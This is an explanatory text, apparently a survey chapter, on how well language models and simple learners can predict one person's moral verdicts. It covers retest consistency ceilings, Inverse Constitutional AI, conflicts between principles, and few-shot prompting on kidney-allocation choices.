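A retest can show how accurate any predictor could be on yes/no verdicts, which is the self-consistency ceiling. Suppose that each time Nora meets a particular case she gives her more usual verdict with probability $a$, which is at least one half. The best possible predictor always names that verdict and is right with probability $a$. If her answers on two occasions are independent, they agree when both are the usual verdict or both are the unusual one, so the probability of agreement is

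$$r = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{r - \frac{1}{2}}{2}}.$$

If Nora repeats 90.5% of her verdicts and is equally steady on every case, then $a$, the chance that any one answer is her usual verdict, is 95%. This ceiling on forecast accuracy is higher than her retest agreement because either of the two answers in a retest can be a slip, while a forecast of her usual verdict is wrong only when the one held-out answer is a slip.

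In practice, $a$ varies from case to case, and a researcher knows only the average agreement. For any single case,

$$a - r = (2a-1)(1-a),$$

which is never negative, so the best accuracy cannot be below the agreement. It equals the agreement if Nora is completely certain about some cases and tosses a coin on the rest. With 81 certain cases and 19 coin tosses out of 100, she repeats 90.5 of her verdicts on average, and the best predictor also gets 90.5 right. At the other extreme, the square-root curve bends downwards, so for a given average agreement, the average of $a$ is highest when every case is alike. The ceiling for average agreement $r$ therefore lies between

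$$r \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{r - \frac{1}{2}}{2}},$$

or between 90.5% and 95% in this example.

In the earlier example, Nora's data raised accuracy from the majority verdict's 80% to 84%. If she repeats 90.5% of her verdicts, even a perfect predictor could have gained only 10.5 to 15 points. The 4-point gain is therefore 27% to 38% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% if she were perfectly consistent.

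The kidney studies report stability, which estimates $a$, so it shouldn't be used as $r$ in the formula. A stability of 86% means that two answers to the same pair would agree between 76% and 86% of the time. Treating 86% as the agreement rate would put the ceiling as high as 92%.

The derivation also assumes that the two answers are independent draws from one fixed tendency. If Nora remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent, agreement rises and the estimated ceiling is too high. If she permanently changes her mind between sessions, the estimated ceiling is too low, because a model given her new view could predict her later verdicts better than her earlier verdicts do.

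The highest accuracy a model can reach also differs between people. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's choices and found that the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap would remain with any method. The gap also grows with delay, as models trained on one session tended to do worse for the least stable group the further ahead they had to predict.

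### Normalised accuracy

Some researchers report normalised accuracy, which is the predictor's accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes its use for digital twins, which are language models that answer survey questions as one real person would, including agents built from interviews. One set of twins built from a long survey scored about 0.72 before normalisation and 0.88 after, which implies that respondents reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of about 0.82.

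The division makes it easier to compare studies whose participants differ in consistency. But a score of 1 only means that the model predicts the person as well as her own earlier answers do, and the derivation above shows that a model can do better. If Nora repeats 90.5% of her yes/no verdicts, a predictor that is right 95% of the time has a normalised accuracy of 1.05. On a pair like contested pair 2, the best possible score could be as high as 1.13.

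Normalising doesn't remove the majority prior, either. In Nora's example, it raises the majority verdict's accuracy from 80% to 0.88 and the accuracy with her data from 84% to 0.93. Both sound close to perfect, so a normalised score should be reported with the normalised score of a baseline that uses no data about the person.

### Several values in one person

So far, this section has explained unstable answers as slips, doubts or changes in one underlying view. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, suggest that a person may instead hold several values, each with its own authority, and that choices between two options cannot reveal all of them. Their argument is mainly mathematical and concerns people who tell a designer how an automated rule should decide.

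Some values apply to a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a rule must hand out two equally useful goods, one at a time, to either Ann or Ben. Nora cares a great deal that each of them gets something, and very slightly favours Ann, who is her cousin. A researcher asks her who should get the first good. If Ben will get the second, equality is a reason to choose Ann, and if Ann will get it, equality is a reason to choose Ben. Nora doesn't know who will get it, so these reasons cancel out and she chooses Ann because of her slight preference. She gives the same answer about the second good. The researcher concludes that Nora cares only about family and gives both goods to Ann, which is close to the worst outcome by Nora's own standards.

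Flanigan and Si prove that when a value cancels out exactly like this, no number of pairwise choices can reveal its weight. The proof assumes that Nora treats every possible arrangement of the other decisions alike. If she assumed instead that Ben usually loses out, her answers would show some concern for equality. Values that only partly cancel also affect people's answers, but a standard method can misinterpret those answers. Someone who wants Ann to get slightly more than half may answer "Ann" both times, and the method then infers that Ann should get everything.

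Values can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. You might have no clear answer to either, in the first case because there are powerful reasons on both sides and in the second because there are hardly any. A forced choice records both in the same way. In their simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision.

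They also went back to 20 interviews about kidney choices and found signs of indecision in 18. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any spoken reasoning, so the count may overstate how often people felt moral conflict.

If this account is right, a single list of principles written from Nora's verdicts can miss some of her beliefs. She may believe that no one should always be the person who covers for others, but a verdict on one colleague and one football match can't show that, so she would have to state it herself. Flanigan and Si similarly propose asking people for their priorities in their own words, then interpreting their choices in light of those priorities.

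A list can also make Nora sound more decided than she is. From her verdict on the niece and the dying aunt, a model might write that kindness outranks honesty, even though she was torn and could have decided the other way a week later. A more faithful list would keep both principles and mark the conflict, so that the executor's forecast for a similar case stays near 50%. Flanigan and Si prove their results for choices between two options, and it is still unknown whether they hold for verdicts on single acts.

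## Writing principles from verdicts and applying them

To predict Nora's verdicts from principles, a system must first write the principles and then apply them to new cases, and it can make mistakes at either stage. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that covers both stages. It reverses Constitutional AI, a training technique in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses it to decide which of two answers is better. The inverse method starts with choices that people have already made and looks for a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce those choices.

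Each item in their data is a pair of texts, usually two chatbot answers, with a record of which one somebody preferred. Later work on the method uses the same kind of data. These preferences are not moral verdicts. Someone might prefer an answer because it is shorter or has a numbered list, so the scores below do not estimate accuracy on moral cases.

### From single choices to a short list

Findeis and colleagues define the goal as

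$$\arg\max_{c}\ \operatorname{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n,$$

where $c$ is a list of principles, $p_o$ the original choices, $p_M(c)$ the choices that model $M$ makes when it receives the list, and $n$ the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of items on which the two sets of choices match. In words, the best list of at most $n$ principles is the one that lets the model reproduce the most choices. Because the definition includes the model, the best list for one model need not be the best for another.

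No program could try every possible list, so the method approximates the goal in five steps. First, a language model receives one choice at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. It does this with two different prompts, because a single prompt tended to miss either the rules that favour good qualities or the rules that favour faults. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which tries to improve the method, points out that all the later steps depend on this one, where the model has to find a general principle in a single choice. From Nora's verdict on the football fan, a model might propose "lying is wrong", "making colleagues cover for you is wrong" or "skipping work for fun is wrong".

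The second and third steps remove near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, so that rules with similar meanings get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors, and the method keeps one randomly chosen rule from each group.

In the fourth step, a model applies each remaining rule to every item and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply. The method compares these records with the person's actual choices. The rule "lying is wrong" applies to three of Nora's cases. It matches her verdict on the football fan but not on the haircut or the dying aunt. The rule "lies that spare feelings are acceptable and lies that win an advantage are wrong" matches all three.

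The last step ranks the rules by the number of items they get right minus the number they get wrong, so the first rule scores −1 and the second +3. The method drops rules that don't help and keeps the top few, usually five. It also drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the items, because they are unlikely to generalise. With twelve verdicts, this removes any rule that applies to just one, such as a rule about comforting the dying, however much that matters to Nora.

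An executor, in most of these experiments a language model, can then use the list to judge new items. The model's prompt contains the list, a new pair of answers, and an instruction to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they don't.

With so few verdicts, a rule can also fit them by luck. Suppose the method tests 40 rules that have nothing to do with Nora's thinking, and each applies to three of her verdicts, with an even chance of matching each one. Each rule then has a one-in-eight chance of matching all three, so we would expect five of the 40 to look perfect until they are tested on held-out verdicts.

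Findeis and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. Replacing the tests and the filter with a random selection of rules lowered agreement by far the most, from 66% to 41% on one dataset described below. Showing the model five choices at once in the first step, instead of one, helped in two of their four experiments and hurt in the other two.

### Preferences the model does not share

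A list of principles is most useful where the person's judgments differ from what the model would predict without it. To test this, Findeis and colleagues first invented three sets of 30 choices. One followed arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry. Another followed rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as preferring true answers to false ones and polite answers to rude ones. The third reversed every choice in the second. Each list was written from and tested on the same 30 choices, so these results are little evidence of how well the lists would predict new ones.

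They then used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of answers to instructions, each judged by four people. They wrote the lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, once with the majority's real choices and once with every choice reversed. The table gives the average agreement over six runs.

| Choices to reproduce | Executor | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 | 38% | 87% |
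| Invented, widely shared rules | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 92% |
| Invented, shared rules reversed | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 84% |
| Real choices (65 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Real choices reversed (65 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| Real choices reversed (65 test pairs) | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 39% |
| Real choices reversed (324 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |
| Real choices reversed (324 test pairs) | GPT-3.5 | 46% | 54% |

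The list slightly lowered accuracy when the model's own judgments were already in line with the preferences. GPT-4o matched 73% of the real choices without a list and 68% with one. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the model followed the five principles in cases where it would otherwise have made a subtler judgment. The instruction to choose at random when no principle applied may also have caused some wrong answers.

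The results on the reversed data show that a list can override the model's own preferences. GPT-4o alone chose wrongly on nearly three quarters of the reversed test pairs, but it chose correctly on 66% when given a few short sentences written from 65 other choices. When the researchers fine-tuned a small answer-scoring model on the same 65 pairs, its agreement rose only from 35% to 38%. In the larger test, with 324 pairs to learn from and 324 to test on, GPT-4o's agreement was 61% with the list and 34% without it. If Nora holds a view that most people reject, a sentence stating it can change what the executor predicts.

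But a person whose every preference is reversed is much easier to describe than a real dissenter, because one insight, that this person likes worse answers, covers most of the data. Someone who knew about the reversal could score 72% on the smaller test, better than the list did, by taking the opposite of GPT-4o's unaided choice each time. The best list for the reversed data included a rule favouring answers with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules like this may evoke an "opposite persona" that picks the worse answer even on pairs that none of the rules covers. Nora agrees with the majority on 80 cases out of 100, so her list would have to show where she disagrees, and none of these tests measures that.

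GPT-3.5 failed the smaller reversed test even with the lists GPT-4o had written, which contained the information it needed, so the problem lay in applying them. It could follow reversed rules in the invented data, where one reply was plainly rude and the other plainly polite. Real pairs differ in less obvious ways, and there it mostly kept to the preferences it had learned in training. Findeis and colleagues describe this as a limited ability to follow principles that oppose those preferences. With the best of the reversed lists, GPT-4o agreed with 70% of the test choices. Claude 3 Opus (59%) and Claude 3 Haiku (60%) fell between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such principles better.

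### Lists for two real users

Findeis and colleagues come closest to predicting an individual's choices in an experiment with two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. They selected these users because the two had different preferences. Judging by the reported percentages, user A had made only 12 choices and user B only 9.

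Without a list of principles, GPT-4o matched 10 of user A's choices and 8 of user B's. Giving it three principles written from each user's own choices raised average agreement to 93% for A and 94% for B, a gain of about one choice for A and half a choice for B. With the lists swapped, agreement was 83% for A, the same as with no list, and 80% for B, lower than with no list.

There were too few choices to hold any back, so the researchers tested each list on the choices it came from. They say they aimed to explain these choices, not to generalise. Some of the principles could hardly generalise, because they describe the questions A happened to ask. One of A's lists, for example, has an item favouring an answer that explains a joke's wordplay and another about the history of the Beatles. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce different lists for different people, but it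 gives no evidence that such a list predicts a person's next choice.

The same limit applies to a test on groups, which used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. For one group of people born in the same region, a list of principles raised agreement from 58% to 77% on the 30 choices it came from. For another group, with 80 choices, agreement rose from 57% to 61%.

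Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match someone's choices without having influenced them. The best list for the real AlpacaEval choices includes a principle to prefer answers with redundant information. The annotators were probably choosing fuller answers, which tend to repeat themselves, rather than looking for redundancy.

On the other hand, a reader can spot problems in a list that would stay hidden in a model's weights. The paper describes one of its invented tastes as preferring green to blue, but the lists it prints favour blue. The best list matched 29 of the 30 choices, which would hardly be possible if the choices had favoured green.

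### Different executors, different answers

A list of principles doesn't rank them or specify what to do when none quite fits. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by a team that includes two of the original researchers, measured how much this matters. The team treated writing the principles, deciding what each one implies for each item, and combining the results as separate steps. They ran the method with six models on each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and tested lists of 30 principles on 128 to 400 held-out choices per dataset.

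For each list, they compared a language-model executor, which reads the principles and picks an answer, with four inspectable executors. Majority vote picks the answer that the most principles support. Priority vote follows the applicable principle that performed best on the training data. The other two learn from the training data how to combine the principles, one with a single decision tree and the other with many small trees added together. The table gives accuracy on held-out choices for the original principles and for a rewritten set described later.

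| Executor | Original principles | Rewritten principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer on only 73.4% of items. Each item had two possible answers, so exactly one executor was right on each of the remaining 26.6%. Because the language model's accuracy was 3.8 points higher, it alone was right on 15.2% of all items, and the vote alone was right on 11.4%, or about three of every seven disagreements. The vote would have been right in fewer disagreements if the language model were simply applying the same rules more carefully, so the two executors were applying substantially different rules.

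Clifford and colleagues attribute the language model's lead to its freedom in applying the principles. A vote can only count what the principles favour, while a language model can ignore a principle that seems irrelevant, interpret a vague one generously, use a criterion that isn't on the list, and settle conflicts by its own preferences. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the model rather than the principles. Their comparison doesn't include an executor that received no principles, so we can't tell how much. In the earlier AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o did better without a list than with one, so the principles may have contributed little to the 64.5%.

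The vote's accuracy also fell from 69.5% on the training choices to 60.7% on new ones, while the language model's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. Clifford and colleagues had selected the principles to give the best possible vote on the training data, which can let in principles that fit by luck. The single decision tree did worst for a different reason. It checks principles one after another, which suits rules where one principle overrides the rest but works very poorly for counting votes. To reproduce a majority of 29 votes exactly, a tree would need at least 16,384 endpoints.

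Executors can also differ before they combine anything, because two models may interpret the same sentence differently. Clifford and colleagues had several models apply the same principles to the same items. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 83% of the time. When both thought it did, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. (The 73% in the paper's abstract is for the rewritten principles.) One model run twice agreed with itself on 81% of these votes, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement between models might be noise, and the rest reflects different readings. Models might well agree less on moral principles, since "serious harm" or "a good excuse" leaves more to interpretation than "a numbered list".

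The choice of model also affects what goes into the list. On PRISM, lists written and applied by DeepSeek v3.1 and by GPT-4o mini predicted held-out choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. But DeepSeek's lists emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o mini's emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. If Nora were asked to correct a list, she might therefore see quite different descriptions of herself depending on the model, with accuracy too similar to show which was closer to the truth.

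### When principles conflict

A list of principles is most clearly insufficient on its own when its principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sorts items by what a set of principles implies about them. In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different answers. In indifference, no principle favours either answer. The principles settle the answer without further judgment only in a consensus.

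They applied 21 principles for chatbots to two datasets about harmful requests, using GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where they agreed, human annotators still chose the other answer 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% in the other. Some of those choices will have been careless, and some will have followed a principle that wasn't among the 21. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this largely reflects consistency with its own judgments, because it had also decided which answers the principles favoured.

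Omar, another invented person, has given six verdicts. He thinks it wrong for a woman to sleep in on the morning she promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, and wrong for a man to keep a borrowed drill for weeks past the promised return date. He accepts a student turning down better-paid work because she promised to cover a colleague's shift. He condemns a landlord who hides a gas leak from his tenants, and a cyclist who rides past a pram rolling towards a busy road. He accepts a stranger smashing a car window to free a baby from the heat.

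A model turns these six verdicts into two principles, "keep promises" and "prevent serious harm". Each principle explains three of the verdicts and doesn't apply to the other three, so almost any executor will reproduce all six.

In the seventh case, a woman with epilepsy has stopped taking her medicine but still drives to work. Her brother, who promised to tell nobody, tells her doctor. "Keep promises" implies that he acted wrongly, and "prevent serious harm" implies that he acted acceptably. A majority vote ties at one each, so the answer is the researcher's default for ties, say "wrong". Priority vote can't break the tie, because both principles have a perfect record. A language model outputs "acceptable", with the explanation that a fatal crash matters more than a broken promise.

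The list doesn't rank lives above promises, because none of Omar's six cases required him to choose between them. That ranking is reasonable, but it came from the executor, most likely from what it has learned about common opinion. If the model and the no-person baseline both give "acceptable" a probability of 80%, Omar's data added nothing to this forecast, and a correct prediction would be due to the majority prior alone. Omar might still answer "wrong", perhaps because he thinks a sister's secret isn't her brother's to tell.

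Two people might give the same six verdicts and disagree about the seventh. Their lists of principles would be identical, so the same executor would make the same forecast for both and be wrong about one of them. Showing the executor their original verdicts would not help, because those are identical too. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles have the same problem. Only a verdict on a case where the principles conflict could distinguish the two people, so a researcher who can ask only a few questions should include some cases of this kind.

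Buyl and colleagues propose summarising the answers with a measure they call principle supremacy. For principles $c$ and $c'$, it is the share of conflicts between them in which the person sides with $c$. If Omar judged ten cases that set a promise against serious harm and sided with the promise in two, the supremacy of promises over harm would be 0.2. An executor could then forecast "acceptable" at about 80% based on Omar's own answers rather than common opinion. The measure is still crude because it does not account for how solemn each promise was or how likely each danger was, and Omar may have sided with the promise only when the danger was remote.

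Different language models might fill the gap differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another, and gave them to twelve models. In one, a user asks for a story that makes teenage shoplifting look exciting and has no moral. In more than 70,000 cases, the responses differed substantially across most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. The models were giving their own responses, not predicting a person's judgments, but similar leanings could affect how an executor handles Omar's seventh case.

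Models still disagree when they apply a longer and more detailed text. Zhang and colleagues also asked three models whether responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's detailed published guidelines for how its models should behave. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, overall agreement among the three was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the requests were selected because models had responded to them differently, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

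Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that this is true of principles in general, not a defect of particular lists. Someone can state a principle clearly and still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how to weigh it against others. Adding more principles can't fully settle these questions, because someone must interpret those as well. Razeghi compares this with the work of judges, who also have discretion but must give reasons that others can review, and proposes that AI systems should likewise record why they let one principle override another. Such a record would show Omar that the forecast rested on ranking a life above a promise, and he could then confirm or reject that ranking.

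### Rewriting the principles

The gap can't be closed, but Clifford and colleagues found that better principles narrow it. Many of the original principles were so narrow that they applied to almost nothing, such as a rule favouring answers with "more specific hashtags". Others were so broad that the executor had to decide what they meant. Clifford and colleagues changed only the writing stage. They tried each candidate principle on a small set of choices and dropped those that rarely applied or were often wrong. If a candidate was only moderately accurate, they gave the model examples that the candidate had got right and wrong, and the model rewrote it to correct the errors while keeping the successes.

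The rewritten principles often include exceptions. One favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The first version of such a rule has no exception, so an executor that also has a rule about brevity must decide which matters more. The rewritten rule states the priority in advance, in words anyone can read.

As a result, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 78.4% of items, up from 73.4%. The vote's accuracy rose by almost four points, to 64.6%, while the language model's rose by one, to 65.5%. The vote was now nearly as accurate as the language model, and anyone can check how it reached an answer. Some of the gain came from the rewriting itself, not just from dropping bad candidates, since votes among rewritten principles were more accurate than votes among unrewritten principles that had passed the same filter.

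Rewriting the principles did little to reduce differences in how models interpreted them. Two models applying the same rewritten principle agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 72% before, a difference well within the margin of error. They agreed slightly less often about whether it applied (81%, down from 83%). Clifford and colleagues think the new principles are less vague but more complicated, and the weakest of the six models had the most trouble with them.

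Rewriting a principle to handle a conflict also requires examples of that conflict. With several hundred choices, a model can find pairs where a rule about detail fails because the user wanted a short answer, and write an exception based on them. Omar's six verdicts contain no such conflict. If a model rewrote his first principle as "keep promises unless someone is in danger", the exception would be the model's own opinion. But the model would have added it while writing the list instead of while applying it, so Omar could at least read it and remove it.

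## Giving the model the person's raw verdicts

Few-shot prompting gives the language model the person's verdicts instead of written principles, so the model has to find the pattern in them every time it makes a prediction.

### What the prompt contains

Dickerson and colleagues print such a prompt for a person who has repeatedly chosen which of two patients should get a kidney. It first explains that only one kidney is available and that the patient who goes without is likely to die within a year. It then tells the model to represent the user's values and lists 20 of the user's decisions, each with the details of both patients and the user's choice. Finally, it gives a new pair and tells the model to answer as if the user were deciding.

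The model continues the pattern it finds in the prompt, so a list of Nora's verdicts makes the model more likely to give a similar verdict on the new case. The examples don't change the model's weights, so the researcher must include them again in each new prompt.

Examples can improve a forecast by showing how often Nora answers "wrong". If she did so in nine of twelve cases, the model should raise its probability of "wrong" for almost any new case, which it can do without understanding any of them. Examples can also show which features matter to her, such as whether a lie benefits the liar. Using these features requires the model to understand something about the cases, but would help it tell the ones she condemns from the ones she excuses.

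A researcher can separate the two effects by shuffling the verdicts. The prompt keeps Nora's cases and verdicts but pairs them at random, so it still shows how often she answers "wrong" but not in which cases. Suppose a model predicts 70% of her held-out verdicts without examples, 74% with shuffled verdicts and 79% with the real ones. The overall rate, together with the format of the examples, would account for about 4 points, and the link between cases and verdicts for about 5.

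If Nora answered "wrong" in seven of her twelve cases, a random shuffle would still give about half of the cases their original verdict, so the researcher should average the results of many shuffles. If she answered "wrong" eleven times, a shuffle would change at most two verdicts, and the researcher would learn very little from it. Shuffled verdicts can also suggest a false pattern and lower the model's score below what it would get if the prompt gave only how often she answers "wrong". The researcher can check for this by testing that prompt too.

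When a person chooses between two patients and the researcher decides at random which one to call A, the share of "A" answers is uninformative, so examples can help only by showing what the person weighs. But if she may also answer "flip a coin", the model can also copy how often she does so.

Models can copy a person's rating habits from examples. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten of a person's earlier answers in the prompt. In one of their datasets, four people rated from −5 to +5 how well one sentence paraphrased another. One rater used 0 far more often than the others, even for unrelated sentences. The models tended to imitate this, and they never predicted 0 for two raters who rarely used it. The models may have copied how often each rater used 0, or a rule about which pairs deserve a 0. Shuffling a rater's answers among the example pairs could show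 which.

### Which examples, how many and in what order

Nora's twelve verdicts easily fit in a prompt, but for someone with hundreds, the researcher may have to choose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition to predict how particular people would label texts. The tasks concerned language, such as recognising irony and sarcasm, not moral judgment. As part of the competition, Ignatev and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ten examples. One method picked the earlier texts most similar to the new one, while avoiding near-repeats. The other picked a sample with the same mix of answers as the person's full record.

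The choice made little difference. The two methods differed by at most 0.02 for any model and dataset on the competition's error measures, which run from 0 to 1. Examples similar in topic may not be the most informative, because people's labels can depend on something else. For a new case about a broken promise, a similarity search would probably retrieve Nora's other promises, but the important feature might be whether her convenience burdened somebody else.

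GPT-4o's error was usually well below that of a predictor that always gave the most frequent answer. On irony, though, its error was 0.29 against the predictor's 0.32, and the other two models did worse than the predictor, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to poor support for some of the nine languages. They did not report results for the same models without examples, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the person's data. The models also often predicted that everyone would agree when people had split. When someone reminisced about coins that went out of use long ago and received the reply "How old are you?", most raters thought the reply was ironic, although it looks like a plain question.

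*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won the competition. When Sorensen and Choi removed its components in turn, they found that the rater's own examples were crucial and that larger models did better. But they had trained their model for this task, first on many datasets that require learning from examples in the prompt and then on the competition's own data. So although their result shows that examples can carry a lot of information about a person, an ordinary chatbot may not use it.

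There is little evidence that more examples help. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how prediction error varied between people across 46 datasets of text ratings and 15 algorithms. These were trained algorithms that fill in missing ratings in a table of people and texts, not prompted language models. Predictions were not significantly worse for people who had rated less of the dataset. Extra ratings from Nora might still help, because the study compared different people, and those who rate a lot may differ in other ways from those who rate little.

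Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger prediction errors for people who disagreed more with the other raters of the same texts. Some of these people may have been careless, and no method could predict a careless rater well. But the pattern also fits the worry that predictors are least accurate for dissenters, since most prediction algorithms rely on other people's ratings.

The order of the material also affects some models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues asked models 14 kidney questions without any personal examples, then repeated them in a different order. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient on six of the 14, and GPT-4o on one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and both DeepSeek models changed none. When the researchers swapped which patient came first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice on five. Nearly all the changes involved patients who differed in their number of dependents. The experiment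 did not vary the order of a person's own decisions, but models that are sensitive to question order may well be sensitive to the order of those decisions too. A researcher can reduce the problem by averaging predictions over several orders.

### Kidney choices by people and by models

Dickerson and colleagues tested few-shot prompting on individuals' moral choices in a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Most of the study compares models with groups of people, and those comparisons help to explain the individual result.

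The 14 questions come from McElfresh and colleagues. Each describes two patients by age, number of drinks a day and number of dependents. Nine questions vary one of these attributes and five vary at least two. People mostly favoured the younger patient, the lighter drinker and the one with more dependents. The models' choices showed the same pattern for age and drinking but not reliably for dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents.

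On these questions, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority's choice. The eight models listed each answered all the questions 60 times, and their figures ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Judging by the results for individual questions, the models' figures count departures from each model's own usual answer, so a model could get a low figure while consistently choosing the patient most people rejected. The models' low variation matters for personalization because it shows how firm their starting preferences are.

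A second set of data comes from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Its researchers first asked people which attributes could fairly decide priority, and most rejected race. They then built eight patient profiles from three accepted attributes: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Dickerson and colleagues used the answers of 289 people who had compared all 28 pairs. Models and people agreed on the two highest-priority profiles and the two lowest. For the four in the middle, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other attributes, whereas people were willing to trade attributes off against each other.

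The third set contains pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues, who classed a pair as uncontroversial when more than 90% of participants agreed and controversial when fewer than 75% did. The models matched people on the uncontroversial pairs, but on several of the controversial ones, most models preferred the patient that most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours she could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

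Dickerson and colleagues also tried rewording the coin-flip option, which the models seldom chose. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed little, though Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were somewhat sensitive to the wording.

### Twenty decisions in the prompt

For the individual experiment, the researchers used a larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues. Each of 132 people saw 40 pairs of patients and chose between the two patients in each pair. The patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents were randomly generated, and nearly everyone saw different pairs. A separate version of the survey also allowed a coin flip. The model received 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20. For comparison, the researchers fitted two small learners to each person's same 20 decisions. One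 was a decision tree, which applies a short series of tests to the attributes, and the other was a neural network with two small layers. The table gives the percentage of the remaining decisions that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Forced choice, no examples | Forced choice, 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
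| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

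In the forced-choice version, examples raised the scores of four language models and lowered those of the other four, so the average barely changed. Each score is based on about 2,640 predictions, so chance could shift it by a point or two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of almost six points is probably real, but it only brought the model up to the score Gemini 1.5 Pro got without examples. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose.

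When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, six of the eight models improved with examples. The examples may have taught the models how often a person declines to choose, though the scores alone can't confirm it. If people flipped in 30% of cases, as in the smaller survey by McElfresh and colleagues, a model that never predicted a coin flip could not score above 70%.

### Why the small learners did better

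The task suits small learners. Each patient is three numbers, so a person's choices can be approximated by

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_a \Delta_a + w_d \Delta_d + w_f \Delta_f)}},$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that she picks patient A, each $\Delta$ is A's value minus B's for age, drinks or dependents, and each $w$ is the weight she gives to that attribute. Twenty choices are enough for a rough estimate of three weights. Suppose patient A is 32 and has two drinks a day, and patient B is 55 and doesn't drink. Someone with weights of −0.04 per year and −0.5 per drink has a 48% chance of picking A. Someone who minds drinking half as much has a 60% chance. A language model has to work out similar trade-offs from 20 short paragraphs, without any step that explicitly fits weights.

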